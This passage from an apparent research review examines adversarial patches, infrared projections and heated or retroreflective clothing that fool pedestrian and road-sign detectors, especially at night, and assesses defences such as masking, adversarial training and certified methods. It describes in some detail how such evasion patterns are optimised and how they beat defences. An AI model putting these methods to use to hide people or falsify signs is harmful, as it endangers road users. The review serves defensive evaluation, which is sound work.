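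Unlike an ordinary projection, an infrared one is invisible to people. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto road signs. They report success rates of up to 100%, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The lamp's strength is fixed, so its effect also shrinks as the surrounding light increases.

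The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter. Yuan and colleagues write that most commercial cameras have one, while Zimmer and colleagues say that car cameras often do not, partly because a filter makes it harder to see in the dark. Adding a filter would block the attack but could make ordinary night detection worse. Instead, they propose software that detects the projected shapes, and report an F1 score of up to 0.99.

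### Repairing the picture and checking the map

In *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) try to remove projected light from the picture before a model reads the sign. They train a network on pairs of clean and artificially spoiled signs. In use, the network combines several views of the same sign, taken as the car approaches, and fills in the spoiled areas. It works with existing cameras and recognition models, and the models don't need retraining. Against infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected patterns, it raised the accuracy of three recognition models by 54.8% on average.

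The repair starts from a cropped picture of the sign, so it can't help if an attack stops the detector from finding the sign. Several views help most when the light degrades each one differently, but a retroreflective patch brightens the same part of the sign in every view. None of Cao and colleagues' four attacks used such a patch. Any network that redraws a sign could also draw the wrong digits, which would be hard for later software to detect.

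Zhou, Yan and Liu suggest checking whether detections change suddenly from one frame to the next. This check could expose a projector switched on for a few seconds, but not a patch that stays bright for the whole approach.

Yuan and colleagues propose comparing the camera's reading of a sign with a detailed digital map. Tsuruoka and colleagues object that such maps are expensive, cover few areas and miss temporary signs. They cite a survey in which 12 of 13 large carmakers relied on cameras alone to recognise signs. Even with a map, the car must decide which source to trust when the two disagree. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car would brake if it saw a 20 km/h sign where its map gave a limit of 80, so a false low limit could still cause harm. If a patch works only after dark, other cars' daytime readings could show what the sign really says. A sign that cars read correctly by day and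 misread at night would stand out, but only after some cars had already misread it.

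## Do infrared cameras solve the problem?

An infrared camera can usually find a pedestrian in the dark, and most printed colour patches hardly affect it. But researchers have hidden people from infrared detectors with other materials, and some of their patterns work against visible and infrared cameras at the same time. Using both cameras together stops many attacks that change only one kind of image. How many it stops depends on how the software combines the two sensors, and part of the benefit may disappear at night.

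### Two kinds of infrared

Near-infrared (NIR) light lies just beyond visible red. Objects at everyday temperatures emit almost none of it, so a NIR camera needs a lamp in the dark. As Niu and colleagues explain, many surveillance cameras use a filter to keep infrared light off the sensor by day. In the dark, the camera moves the filter aside and relies on LEDs around the lens, whose light has a wavelength of about 850 nanometres and is invisible to people. A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records radiation that objects emit because they are warm, at a wavelength roughly ten times as long.

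A printed colour pattern largely disappears in near-infrared (NIR) images for two reasons. The sensor's red, green and blue filters all let through about the same amount of light near 850 nanometres, so the image is grey. Many dyes that look very different to the eye also reflect nearly the same share of this light, so a brightly patterned shirt comes out plain and pale.

In a thermal image, a patch printed on a shirt looks as bright as the cloth around it, because the body warms both and ordinary inks and fabrics radiate heat about equally well. The patch can still show up if the sun has warmed some colours more than others.

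### Redrawing a person in near-infrared

To attack a near-infrared detector, Niu and colleagues made a pattern from materials that look different at 850 nanometres. A retroreflective material looks white because it returns the lamp's light to the camera lens beside it, while a material that absorbs this light looks black. Even a retroreflective material that is black to the eye looks white to the camera, so the pattern can pass for ordinary dark clothing.

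They divided a digital human body into 31 parts, each either entirely bright or entirely dark. They kept the head, hands and feet dark because these are hard to cover, which leaves 26 parts and about 67 million possible patterns. To search them, they used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. It starts with 1,000 patterns and draws each on moving digital people in front of real NIR backgrounds.
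2. It runs the detector on the pictures and averages its confidence that the figures are people.
3. It selects patterns for the next round, favouring those with low confidence.
4. It swaps parts between some patterns, occasionally flips a part from bright to dark or the reverse, and repeats the process.

The probability of selecting pattern $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{c_{\max}-c_i}{\sum_j (c_{\max}-c_j)}$$

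where $c_i$ is the detector's average confidence for that pattern and $c_{\max}$ is the highest average in the round. This black-box search needs only the detector's scores, but with 300 pictures per pattern, each round takes about 300,000 trials. An attacker would need a copy of the detector, or a similar one, because a stranger's security camera doesn't give out its scores.

The researchers then put the pattern on real clothes and photographed the wearer from all sides. They also tested clothes that looked white all over in near-infrared. They measured attack success as the share of detections lost compared with ordinary clothes.

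| Distance | Detected in ordinary clothes | Attack success, all white | Attack success, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 32.6% | 76.2% |
| 4 m | 98.8% | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| 5 m | 96.3% | 28.3% | 96.4% |
| Average | 98.4% | 31.5% | 87.9% |

The detector's mean confidence was 0.810 for ordinary clothes, 0.408 for white ones and 0.088 for the pattern. The clean detection rate was 98.4%, so darkness explains almost none of the misses. Brightness alone doesn't explain them either, because the pattern hid about 82% of the people the detector would still have found in white clothes. The camera's own lamp gives the pattern its strong contrast, and each bright or dark area covers a whole body part, so noise hardly affects the pattern.

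Niu and colleagues think the result was weaker at 3 metres because the dark material no longer looked fully black and the uncovered head, hands and feet were easier to see. They expect the attack to suit real surveillance cameras, which are usually farther away. The attack may also have been easier at 5 metres because the detector's confidence in the person in ordinary clothes had already fallen from 0.888 to 0.715. The test does not show what happens beyond 5 metres, where the lamp's light gets weaker.

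Training on NIR pictures did not help the detector. In digital tests, the pattern succeeded in 47% of cases against a standard YOLOv5 and in 93% after the researchers trained it further on 13,000 NIR video frames. They conclude that such detectors are fragile because clothes look uniform in NIR. However, random patterns also succeeded in 80% of cases against the retrained detector, compared with 13% against the standard one. The training frames showed only 13 people, so the detector may have failed on almost any unfamiliar clothing. More varied training data might correct this.

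A more basic defence is to move the lamp away from the lens. The retroreflected light would then miss the camera, and the bright parts of the pattern would go dark. Niu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and they note that a separate lamp takes up more space and something may block its light. Moving the lamp also wouldn't stop an attacker who brings their own infrared lamp, as in Zimmer and colleagues' projections onto road signs.

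### Drawing with heat

A thermal camera records both the radiation that a surface emits and the radiation that it reflects from its surroundings. The total from each square metre is approximately

$$M = \varepsilon\sigma T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_s^4$$

where

- $T$ is the temperature of the surface and $T_s$ that of its surroundings, both measured from absolute zero;
- $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, which is close to 1 for cloth and rubber and close to 0 for polished metal;
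- $\sigma$ is a physical constant.

An attacker can therefore draw a pattern by changing the temperature of a surface or its emissivity.

Insulation keeps the outer surface of clothing cooler. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a computed pattern of insulating material lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64.6%. A random pattern lowered it by 28.3%. Fully insulated clothing lowered it by only 22.8%, probably because a cool figure still has the outline of a person. A later design of insulating squares, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), had a success rate of 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors against YOLOv9.

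The physics suggests that darkness affects each kind of thermal pattern differently:

| Source of the pattern | What it depends on | Expected effect at night |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation on a person | A body warmer than its surroundings | Stronger in cold weather |
| Colours that absorb different amounts of sunlight | Sunshine | Fades after sunset |
| Built-in heating | A power supply | Continues to work |
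| Materials with different emissivity | A difference in temperature between the surface and its surroundings | Works on a warm body, may fade on a parked car |

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, are more optimistic about emissivity. They argue that patterns based on sunlight or heating are unstable because temperatures change, whereas a patch made of materials with different emissivity keeps its relative contrast by day and at night. But their simulation includes only the emitted radiation. With both terms, the difference between two materials at the same temperature is

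$$(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\,\sigma\,(T^4-T_s^4)$$

which is zero when the surface is as warm as its surroundings. Suppose a car is at 15 °C, its surroundings are at 10 °C, and the two materials have emissivities of 0.90 and 0.15. The emitted radiation alone differs by 293 watts per square metre, but the total differs by only about 20. Huang and colleagues mention reflection but expect emission to dominate in typical driving conditions. That is more plausible for a warm car than for one that has been parked all night, although a roof under a clear sky would keep more contrast because its shiny areas reflect the cold sky.

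Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 56.5% in simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, about three times the rate of an earlier attack. They give no separate figure for night. Because they generated the thermal images with the simplified formula, the test can't show whether the real contrast would persist.

### One object against two sensors

The patch in *CDUPatch* needs only printed colours to mislead detectors in both visible and thermal pictures, because dark colours absorb more sunlight and get warmer. The researchers photographed printed colour samples with both types of camera and trained a small network to predict each colour's thermal brightness. This let them calculate how changing a colour would affect detection in both pictures. Without the network, the patch's success rate against YOLOv5 in thermal pictures fell from 73.8% to 20.7%.

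The paper's own formula for the temperature of a coloured surface shows the problem with using this patch at night:

$$T_{\text{surface}} = \left(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma} + T_{\text{air}}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white, and $G$ is the strength of the sunlight. The table shows the formula's results for air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.95. Real differences are smaller because the air also cools the surfaces, which the formula ignores.

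| Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Black area | White area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800, strong sun | 106 °C | 46 °C | 60 °C |
| 100, overcast | 35 °C | 24 °C | 12 °C |
| 0, night | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 °C |

*CDUPatch* argues that the effect is dependable because sunlight reaches the patch even in cloudy weather. At night there is no sunlight, and the paper reports no success rate for a real patch after dark. It does report a digital success rate of 73.1% on LLVIP, a low-light dataset of paired visible and infrared pictures. But the network's only input is colour, so it adds the same sun-warmed pattern at any hour. On a real street at night, the patch would lack that pattern and would have to work through the visible camera alone.

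Heated clothing does not depend on the sun. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on heating pads. The pads form a warm pattern that shows up on a thermal camera. Their heat also turns a black dye transparent, which reveals a printed pattern to a visible-light camera. The change takes up to 50 seconds.

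Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but they illustrate this with pictures and videos and give no rates for each place or time of day. Their digital tests give a less favourable result for visible light:

| Detector | Success in visible pictures | Success in infrared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
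| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% |

The visible and infrared pictures come from different datasets, so the table doesn't show how often the shirt would hide the same person from both cameras. In the filmed tests, the shirt became less effective against the visible camera beyond 30 metres but still worked against the thermal camera. Darkness would probably have a similar effect, because the printed pattern needs light but the heating doesn't.

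Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, provide the best real-world test of paired sensors. Each small area of their clothing is either printed fabric, which can be any colour but shows the body's warmth, or metal film, which looks cool to the thermal camera but has a fixed visible colour. In each round of optimisation, the researchers adjusted only the colours in a random selection of areas and only the choice of material in the rest.

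They filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors and took 5,220 pairs of pictures from the videos. Early-fusion detectors combine the two pictures in each pair, mid-level-fusion detectors combine features inside the network, and late-fusion detectors combine the final predictions. The last column shows conditional attack success, estimated from the totals.

| Detector | Missed, ordinary clothes | Missed, random pattern | Missed, computed pattern | Conditional success |
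|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% | 69% |
| Mid-level fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% | 71% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% | 75% |
| Visible only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% | 57% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% | 60% |

A random arrangement of the same materials made almost no difference, so the computed pattern caused nearly all the additional misses. The researchers filmed from morning to nightfall but combined all the hours into one result, so, as with Long and colleagues' shirt, it is unclear how well the clothing works at night.

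### Does a second sensor stop ordinary patches?

A patch that changes only the visible image is much less effective against a detector that also uses a thermal image. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) attacked COMO, a detector that combines features from both images. In digital tests on drone images, their basic patch had a success rate of 32.3%. Adding a matching infrared pattern raised the rate to 53.1%.

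These researchers also found that fused detectors depend on both cameras showing an object in the same place. They used software to cut the object out of the infrared picture, fill the gap and paste the object back at most 12 to 48 pixels away, depending on its size. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector found nothing at either position. Adding this shift to a camouflaged patch raised the success rate from 44.2% to 60.2%.

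Zhu, Ming and colleagues shift an object in one camera's picture but not the other's, to represent the mismatch that arises when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. A printed patch cannot cause this shift. At night, a visible camera's longer exposure could make the mismatch worse. They did not test the shift without a patch, so it is unclear how well the mismatch alone would hide an object.

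### Lidar and radar

A printed patch doesn't change the distances that lidar measures, but it can still hide an object from a detector that combines lidar with cameras. Park, Liu and colleagues showed this for one fusion model in *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021). In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked six newer models by changing only the camera image. A patch on the target object lowered the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156.

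A patch elsewhere in the scene worked on only some of these models. Cheng and colleagues first measured which parts of the picture could influence each detector. In two models the background was vulnerable too, and a patch there lowered mAP from 0.824 to 0.353. A patch on the road did not affect another model. The attack works because the network merges camera and lidar features before detecting objects, so misleading camera features can outweigh correct distances from the lidar.

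Radar does not prevent this kind of failure either. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. Disturbing the camera picture greatly reduced performance even though the radar data was correct, while disturbing the radar data did much less harm. They attribute this partly to the systems' heavy dependence on detailed camera features. The disturbances were blur and lens distortion, not patches, but motion blur is also common in night pictures.

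These results are consistent with the earlier night test on nuScenes, in which a detector with radar did much better than a camera-only one. Radar can improve detection a lot on average without protecting against a misleading camera image. Neither the lidar nor the radar study reports separate results for patches at night. A visible patch might have less influence then because the camera contributes less, but a detector trained mainly on daytime data may still rely too much on the camera.

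### What should happen when the sensors disagree?

A system can run a separate detector for each sensor and combine their results with a simple rule, instead of merging the data inside one network. In the clothing experiment, the visible detector missed 61.2% of people and the thermal one 64.4%. If the system reports a person whenever either detector finds one, it misses between 26% and 61%, depending on how often both miss the same person. If it requires both detectors to agree, it misses at least 64%. All three fused detectors missed more than 73%, so the first rule would have done better than any of them, though the detectors also differ in other ways.

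Separate detectors don't reliably resist patterns designed for other systems. In digital tests by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, patterns computed on the fused detectors fooled a separate pair of YOLOv11 detectors in at most 1% of cases, but fooled a separate pair of Deformable DETR detectors in 49% to 92%. An attacker can also target several designs with one pattern. A pattern computed on the three fused detectors and the YOLOv11 pair together fooled each of them in at least 96% of cases.

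If the system accepts either detector's result, a false alarm from one is enough to make a car brake. The rule also protects less in the dark, because if the visible-light detector misses a pedestrian on an unlit street, an attacker has to fool only the thermal one.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues recommend that systems estimate how reliable each sensor is and check whether the sensors agree. By day, a person who appears in the thermal image but not in the visible one is a useful warning of a patch. At night this mismatch is common even without an attack, so a check that ignores the light level would either raise constant false alarms or have to allow the mismatch that a patch causes.

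## Do defences against patches hold at night?

Patch defences probably work less well at night, but nobody seems to have published separate results for real night pictures. The closest evidence is an experiment at five light levels, where the defences worked better as the light got stronger. Darkness should affect each type of defence differently, because masking software has to recognise the patch, adversarial training depends on the detector's training pictures, and certified masking depends on a limit to the patch's size.

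### Finding and masking the patch

Most defences search the picture for a patch, cover that area with a plain colour or repaint it, and pass the result to the detector. They differ in how they recognise a patch. The last column of the table is inferred from how cameras behave in the dark.

| Method | Areas it masks | Probable problem at night |
|---|---|---|
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | Noise adds such changes everywhere |
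| Jedi | High entropy (pixel values that vary unpredictably) | Noise raises the entropy of plain walls and roads |
| Zmask | Areas that trigger unusually strong responses inside the detector | Headlights may trigger them too |
| SAC, NAPGuard | Areas that resemble the patches in their training data | Dark, grainy patches look different |
| PAD | Areas that differ from their surroundings in content and in how well they compress | So does a lit sign on a dark street |
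| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean pictures cannot reproduce | It may not reproduce grain and glare either |

A rough calculation shows how strongly noise could affect a method like LGS. Suppose a plain wall yields 4,000 electrons per pixel by day and 40 at night, the read noise is 3 electrons, and the camera amplifies the night picture 100 times. The typical difference between neighbouring wall pixels is then about 90 by day and 990 at night. If the software flags every difference above 500, it flags almost none of the wall by day and about 61% of it at night. Raising the threshold to 3,000 would solve this, but the software would miss a patch made of similar colours. Cameras remove some noise and LGS combines many pixels, so the real effect would be smaller, but the best threshold would still depend on the light.

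Low contrast causes the opposite problem by making the edges inside a patch less abrupt. Shao's low-contrast patches, especially the larger ones, still fooled classifiers. In a dim picture with little noise, the edge cue could therefore fade while the patch still works.

Headlights and bright signs could cause false alarms in defences that mask suspected patches. A road sign is a compact, high-contrast pattern, and it stands out even more in headlights. If the defence masks the sign, the detector misses it even without an attack. Harmless clothes can cause a similar problem by day. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, dressed digital people in harmless random patterns. Faster R-CNN's AP for these people was 0.885 without a defence and 0.485 with the SAC defence, presumably because SAC masked the people along with their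 clothes.

### What the 2025 benchmark measured

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine masking methods and two certified defences. Its dataset contains 94,000 pictures based on two collections of ordinary photographs, with 94 patches made using 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The table shows the AP for people with seven of the masking methods, averaged over the detectors. The patches lower this AP, and the last column shows the share of the loss that each method recovered.

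| Defence | AP without patch | AP with patch | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.927 | 0.307 | |
| NutNet | 0.894 | 0.765 | 74% |
| PAD | 0.914 | 0.761 | 73% |
| NAPGuard | 0.927 | 0.759 | 73% |
| LGS | 0.866 | 0.716 | 66% |
| SAC | 0.927 | 0.609 | 49% |
| Jedi | 0.879 | 0.589 | 45% |
| Zmask | 0.910 | 0.567 | 42% |

Some of these methods are too slow for use in a car. SAC takes about 44 milliseconds per picture and NutNet about 71, but PAD takes about 30 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time.

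The same researchers then ran the defences on their photographs of printed patches at five light levels. The defended detectors did better as the light increased, but this may not mean that the defences work better in good light, because the patches also got weaker. For example, a patch in bright light could lower the AP from 0.95 to 0.75, and a defence could bring it back to 0.85. In dim light, the patch could lower the AP from 0.85 to 0.45, and the defence could bring it back to 0.65. The defence restores half of the loss both times, but the defended score is much lower in dim light. The researchers don't report the AP without a patch at each light level, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

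PAD did worse in these photographs than its digital results suggest, because it often mistook people for patches. The physical test in the paper that introduced it, *PAD* (2024), can't show how well it works in poor light. The researchers filmed nine printed patches in five indoor and outdoor scenes. Because light, distance and angle affected the patches so much, they kept 1,100 pictures in which the attacks were relatively successful. This selection is reasonable for testing a defence against strong attacks, but it probably removed many of the pictures in which the light had weakened the patch.

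### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the picture. The defender computes attacks during training and teaches the detector to find the objects anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; J\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

As in the EOT formula, $J$ is the error of the detector $h_\theta$ on a picture $x$ with true labels $y$, but here $\delta$ can be any change to the picture. The maximisation finds a strong attack within set limits, and the minimisation trains the detector on the attacked picture.

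Objects can appear anywhere in a picture, so a patch has a vast number of possible positions. *IPG* (2025) explains that this makes it impractical to compute a new patch for a detector at every training step. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT* (2025), use a shortcut:

1. They give each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch and put the patch at a random position within the object's box.
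2. They divide the patch into 64 cells and keep the half where a change would affect the detector's error most.
3. They alter those cells strongly and add faint noise to the whole picture, at most 4 steps on the scale of 255, choosing both to increase the error.
4. They train the detector on the result and reuse the same calculations for the next attack, so training takes about as long as usual.

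The faint noise should help against patterns that cover far more of a person than the training patches do. The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for people. Each attack targeted the defended detector.

| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Patterned clothes | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.373 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| SAC | 0.962 | 0.571 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Jedi | 0.923 | 0.644 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
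| Training with faint noise only | 0.959 | 0.561 | 0.305 | 0.396 |
| PBCAT | 0.954 | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.564 |

PBCAT is clearly the strongest of these defences, and it lowers AP on clean photographs by less than 0.01. Li and colleagues also tested it on four indoor and outdoor videos of people in adversarial clothes, and it detected the people in most frames. They don't mention a night video. They argue that digital tests are sufficient because differences in light and printing make real attacks weaker. Digital tests may not be sufficient at night, when even a weakened patch can hide a person whose detection score is already close to the threshold.

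Experiments with image classifiers suggest that adversarial training would help with the noise in night pictures but not with their low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), adversarial training made classifiers more accurate on noisy pictures and many blurred ones, but cut their accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe loss of contrast. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes a network more robust to changes in fine detail, which is mainly what noise affects, but less robust to changes in coarse structure, which loss of contrast affects. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports a benefit for each general type of degraded picture, but results for fog and low contrast in particular got worse with every method.

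PBCAT's faint noise may also be too strong for night pictures. Suppose a dark coat has a pixel value of 12 and the wall behind it a value of 8. Changing each pixel by up to 4 could make the coat and the wall identical. Li and colleagues suspect that training with very large patches failed because the patches destroyed too much information about the object, and noise could do the same to a dark pedestrian. A defender might need a lower noise limit for dark pictures, but nobody seems to have tested this.

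Repeatedly training a detector against new patches protects it only partly. Bayer and colleagues trained a YOLOv10 model against a patch, computed a new patch against the hardened model, and continued for five rounds. When each round used only the latest patch, the patches still lowered the AP for people by 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16, from a baseline of 0.52 with grey patches. Including all earlier patches in the training made later models more robust, but new patches still partly worked against them. The optimisation randomly varied the patches' colours, but the study has no separate night test.

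### A defence for patches and noise together

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested a patch finder on pictures with both a patch and noise. The finder uses a vision transformer to convert each picture into numbers, which a simple classifier uses to decide whether the picture contains a patch. Kumar and Agarwal pasted ten patches into photographs from two collections to make 40,000 pictures, and added three types of noise to the test pictures. One was shot noise, which is common in pictures taken in the dark.

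The system, trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, was right about 80% of the time on one collection and 77% on the other. Noise lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. With patches from the training data, noise reduced the accuracy of a version with a different network only from 97.8% to 95.9% on the first collection. Unfamiliar patches were therefore a bigger problem than noise. Adding random noise to the training pictures didn't help, as accuracy on unfamiliar patches with unfamiliar noise stayed at about 80%.

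These pictures are noisy but not dark, and the patches keep their full contrast, so the system probably has an easier task than it would at night. It also reports only that a patch is present, not where it is, so a car could not use its output to mask the patch.

Kumar and Agarwal also measured how patches and noise affect detectors. YOLOv8's mAP was 0.367 on clean pictures, 0.334 with a patch and 0.159 with both a patch and noise. They conclude that noise makes the attack stronger, but noise alone could account for nearly all of the additional loss, and they don't give the mAP for noise without a patch.

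Their results for image classifiers are better evidence that noise can help a patch. For ResNet-18, noise raised the attack success rate from 46% to about 78%. These rates are much lower than the share of wrong labels, so they seem to count only pictures that received the label the attacker wanted. Noise alone would rarely produce that label. The thin-margin prediction therefore seems to hold for these classifiers, at least while the patch keeps its full contrast.

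### Certified masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can defeat it for certain objects or pictures. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, proposed the first such defence after simple white-box attacks had broken most defences that preprocess the picture.

ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, masks different parts of the picture in turn and runs the detector on each masked copy. If the masks allow for every possible patch position, at least one copy no longer contains the patch. The guarantee covers an object if the detector can still find it in that copy, wherever the patch is.

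DetectorGuard uses a second network that judges small areas of the picture separately, so a patch can affect only its immediate surroundings. The system raises an alarm if this network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard has almost no effect on performance on clean pictures. But Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, points out that a human then has to respond to the alarm.

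In the 2025 benchmark, the two defences with a proof, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, restored less of YOLOv3's AP than NutNet, which has none. One strong patch on each person lowered the AP to 0.322. DetectorGuard raised it to 0.685, ObjectSeeker to 0.692 and NutNet to 0.874. ObjectSeeker also requires the expected number of patches as an input, and its computing time grows exponentially with that number.

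None of these results is from night pictures, but the way the proofs work suggests two problems. The first is that they may cover fewer pedestrians at night. If a detector finds only 60 of 100 pedestrians without a patch, a proof that starts from those detections covers at most 60. It probably covers fewer, because when a mask hides part of the body, the detector may miss a pedestrian whose score was just above the threshold.

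A more serious problem is that the proofs assume a patch changes only a limited area of the picture. At night, a patch that reflects headlights could spread flare over its surroundings, and automatic exposure could then darken the whole picture. The proofs would no longer apply. A fixed exposure and a larger assumed patch size would help, but a fixed exposure suits fewer scenes, and a larger assumed patch requires larger masks, which hide more of each object.

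### Does brightening the picture help?

Low-light enhancement may restore the object, the patch or both. No one seems to have published an experiment that uses a patch to attack a detector whose input comes from a low-light enhancer, or that uses brightening as a defence. Researchers have studied attacks on software that enhances underwater pictures, as in *Unrevealed Threats* (2024), and on software that removes rain or haze. The "attack" in *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) is simulated camera noise for training an enhancer, rather than an adversarial patch.

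Enhancement helps the defender if it raises an unpatched person's score by more than it increases the drop a patch causes. The table gives invented examples for a detector with a threshold of 0.5.

| Picture | Score without patch | Drop caused by patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Enhanced, mainly restores the person | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Enhanced, mainly restores the patch | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

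Both enhanced pictures would look like an improvement in a test without patches. The effect on a patch probably depends on its pattern. An enhancer that smooths away noise may also remove a fine pattern, but large blocks of strong contrast would survive and become clearer. If the enhancer is a neural network, a white-box attacker can also include it when computing the patch, so that the patch works after brightening.

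Even without an attacker, brightening every image is a bad idea. In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026), enhancement at dusk cut the mAP of four detectors by 16.1% to 30.7%. At night it helped a transformer and a small YOLO model, but it harmed Faster R-CNN except in the most severe darkness. A system should therefore enhance images only when it is dark enough, using a threshold chosen for its own detector. Enhancement can require very little extra computation. In *Leveraging Content and Context Cues for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2024), the enhancer added 0.08 billion operations to the detector's 225.53 billion.

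### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences work well only against attackers who don't account for them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made real shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning around in them. They counted an attack as successful if Faster R-CNN drew no sufficiently accurate box around the person with a confidence above 0.5. They designed one set of clothes to fool the undefended detector and another to fool three versions at once: the undefended one, one with adversarial training and one that limits unusually strong internal responses.

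| Defence | Success, clothes for undefended detector | Success, clothes for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The second set of clothes also worked against LGS and Jedi, which were not among its three targets, so the attackers didn't need to know every defence in detail. Clothes computed only against adversarial training defeated it 76.6% of the time. That version of adversarial training used faint noise rather than patches, so PBCAT might do better. Zhang and colleagues don't report a night test.

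*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also found SAC easy to bypass, while PAD held up relatively well. One reason is that attackers can't calculate gradients through part of PAD, so the researchers had to make patches that blended in with their surroundings. The result may overstate PAD's strength, since a search that uses only the detector's scores needs no gradients. Lowering a patch's entropy to get past Jedi also makes the patch less effective, which is a more basic obstacle for attackers. But Jedi's AP of 0.023 against patterned clothes shows that this obstacle disappears when the pattern covers most of the body.

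At night, an attacker who knows the defence can also choose the light in which it works worst. If the system changes its behaviour at a certain light level, the attacker may look for weaknesses just above or below that level, or use a lamp to trigger the change. A defender therefore has to test the defence again in each kind of light, with new patches made for each.

### What would a lighting-aware defence need?

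A defence that masks patches would have to be trained on night pictures containing patches that match the light and noise of the scene. Training on bright patches pasted into dark photographs could teach it to recognise anything too bright for its surroundings. It would then mask lit signs and miss real patches, which darken with the scene.

More varied training data can make a defence much more effective. When the benchmark's researchers retrained SAC on their larger dataset, its AP against a type of patch left out of the retraining rose from 0.042 to 0.713. For classifiers, *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) proposes adding unevenly lit pictures to the training data as a defence against lighting attacks.

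Adversarial methods can also improve ordinary detection at night. Wang and colleagues used one to adapt a detector from the day images of BDD100K to the night ones, and it did better than 2PCNet, a method designed for night. But they note that some combinations of adversarial learning and self-training suppress features the detector needs at night and leave it worse than before adaptation.

The system would also need a separate threshold for each light level. The camera's exposure time and gain are a better guide to the light than the brightness of the picture, because the camera compensates for darkness. For light level $\ell$, the defender could choose

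$$\tau_\ell = \min\{\tau : F_\ell(\tau)\le q\}$$

where $F_\ell(\tau)$ is the share of clean frames at that light level in which the defence wrongly reports a patch with threshold $\tau$, and $q$ is the highest acceptable share. If noise and glare make clean night pictures look more suspicious, $\tau_\ell$ has to rise, and the defence will miss more real patches. Using the daytime threshold instead would cause more false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% means 90 alarms per minute at 30 frames per second.

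Measuring $F_\ell$ requires clean night scenes with headlights, wet roads and lit signs. It would be useful to test Mu's defence for cars on such scenes. The defence compares the detector's current output with its output half a second earlier. If the two differ too much, it searches for the pixels responsible and masks them. Mu tested it on 100 BDD100K videos, with and without a moving digital patch.

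| Defence | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Frames per second without patch | Frames per second with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.22 | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 0.38 | 0.30 | 35 | 35 |
| Mu's method | 0.44 | 0.36 | 56 | 20 |

For large patches, Mu reports a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.95, which implies that the comparison wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean frames. These false alarms did little damage because the second step often found nothing to mask. Mu expects that step to ignore sudden changes in lighting too, because they don't make any small area stand out. But an oncoming headlight may stand out, because it is small and very bright. BDD100K contains many night videos, so 100 randomly chosen videos probably include dozens shot at night. Splitting the existing results by time of day would show whether false alarms increase in the dark.

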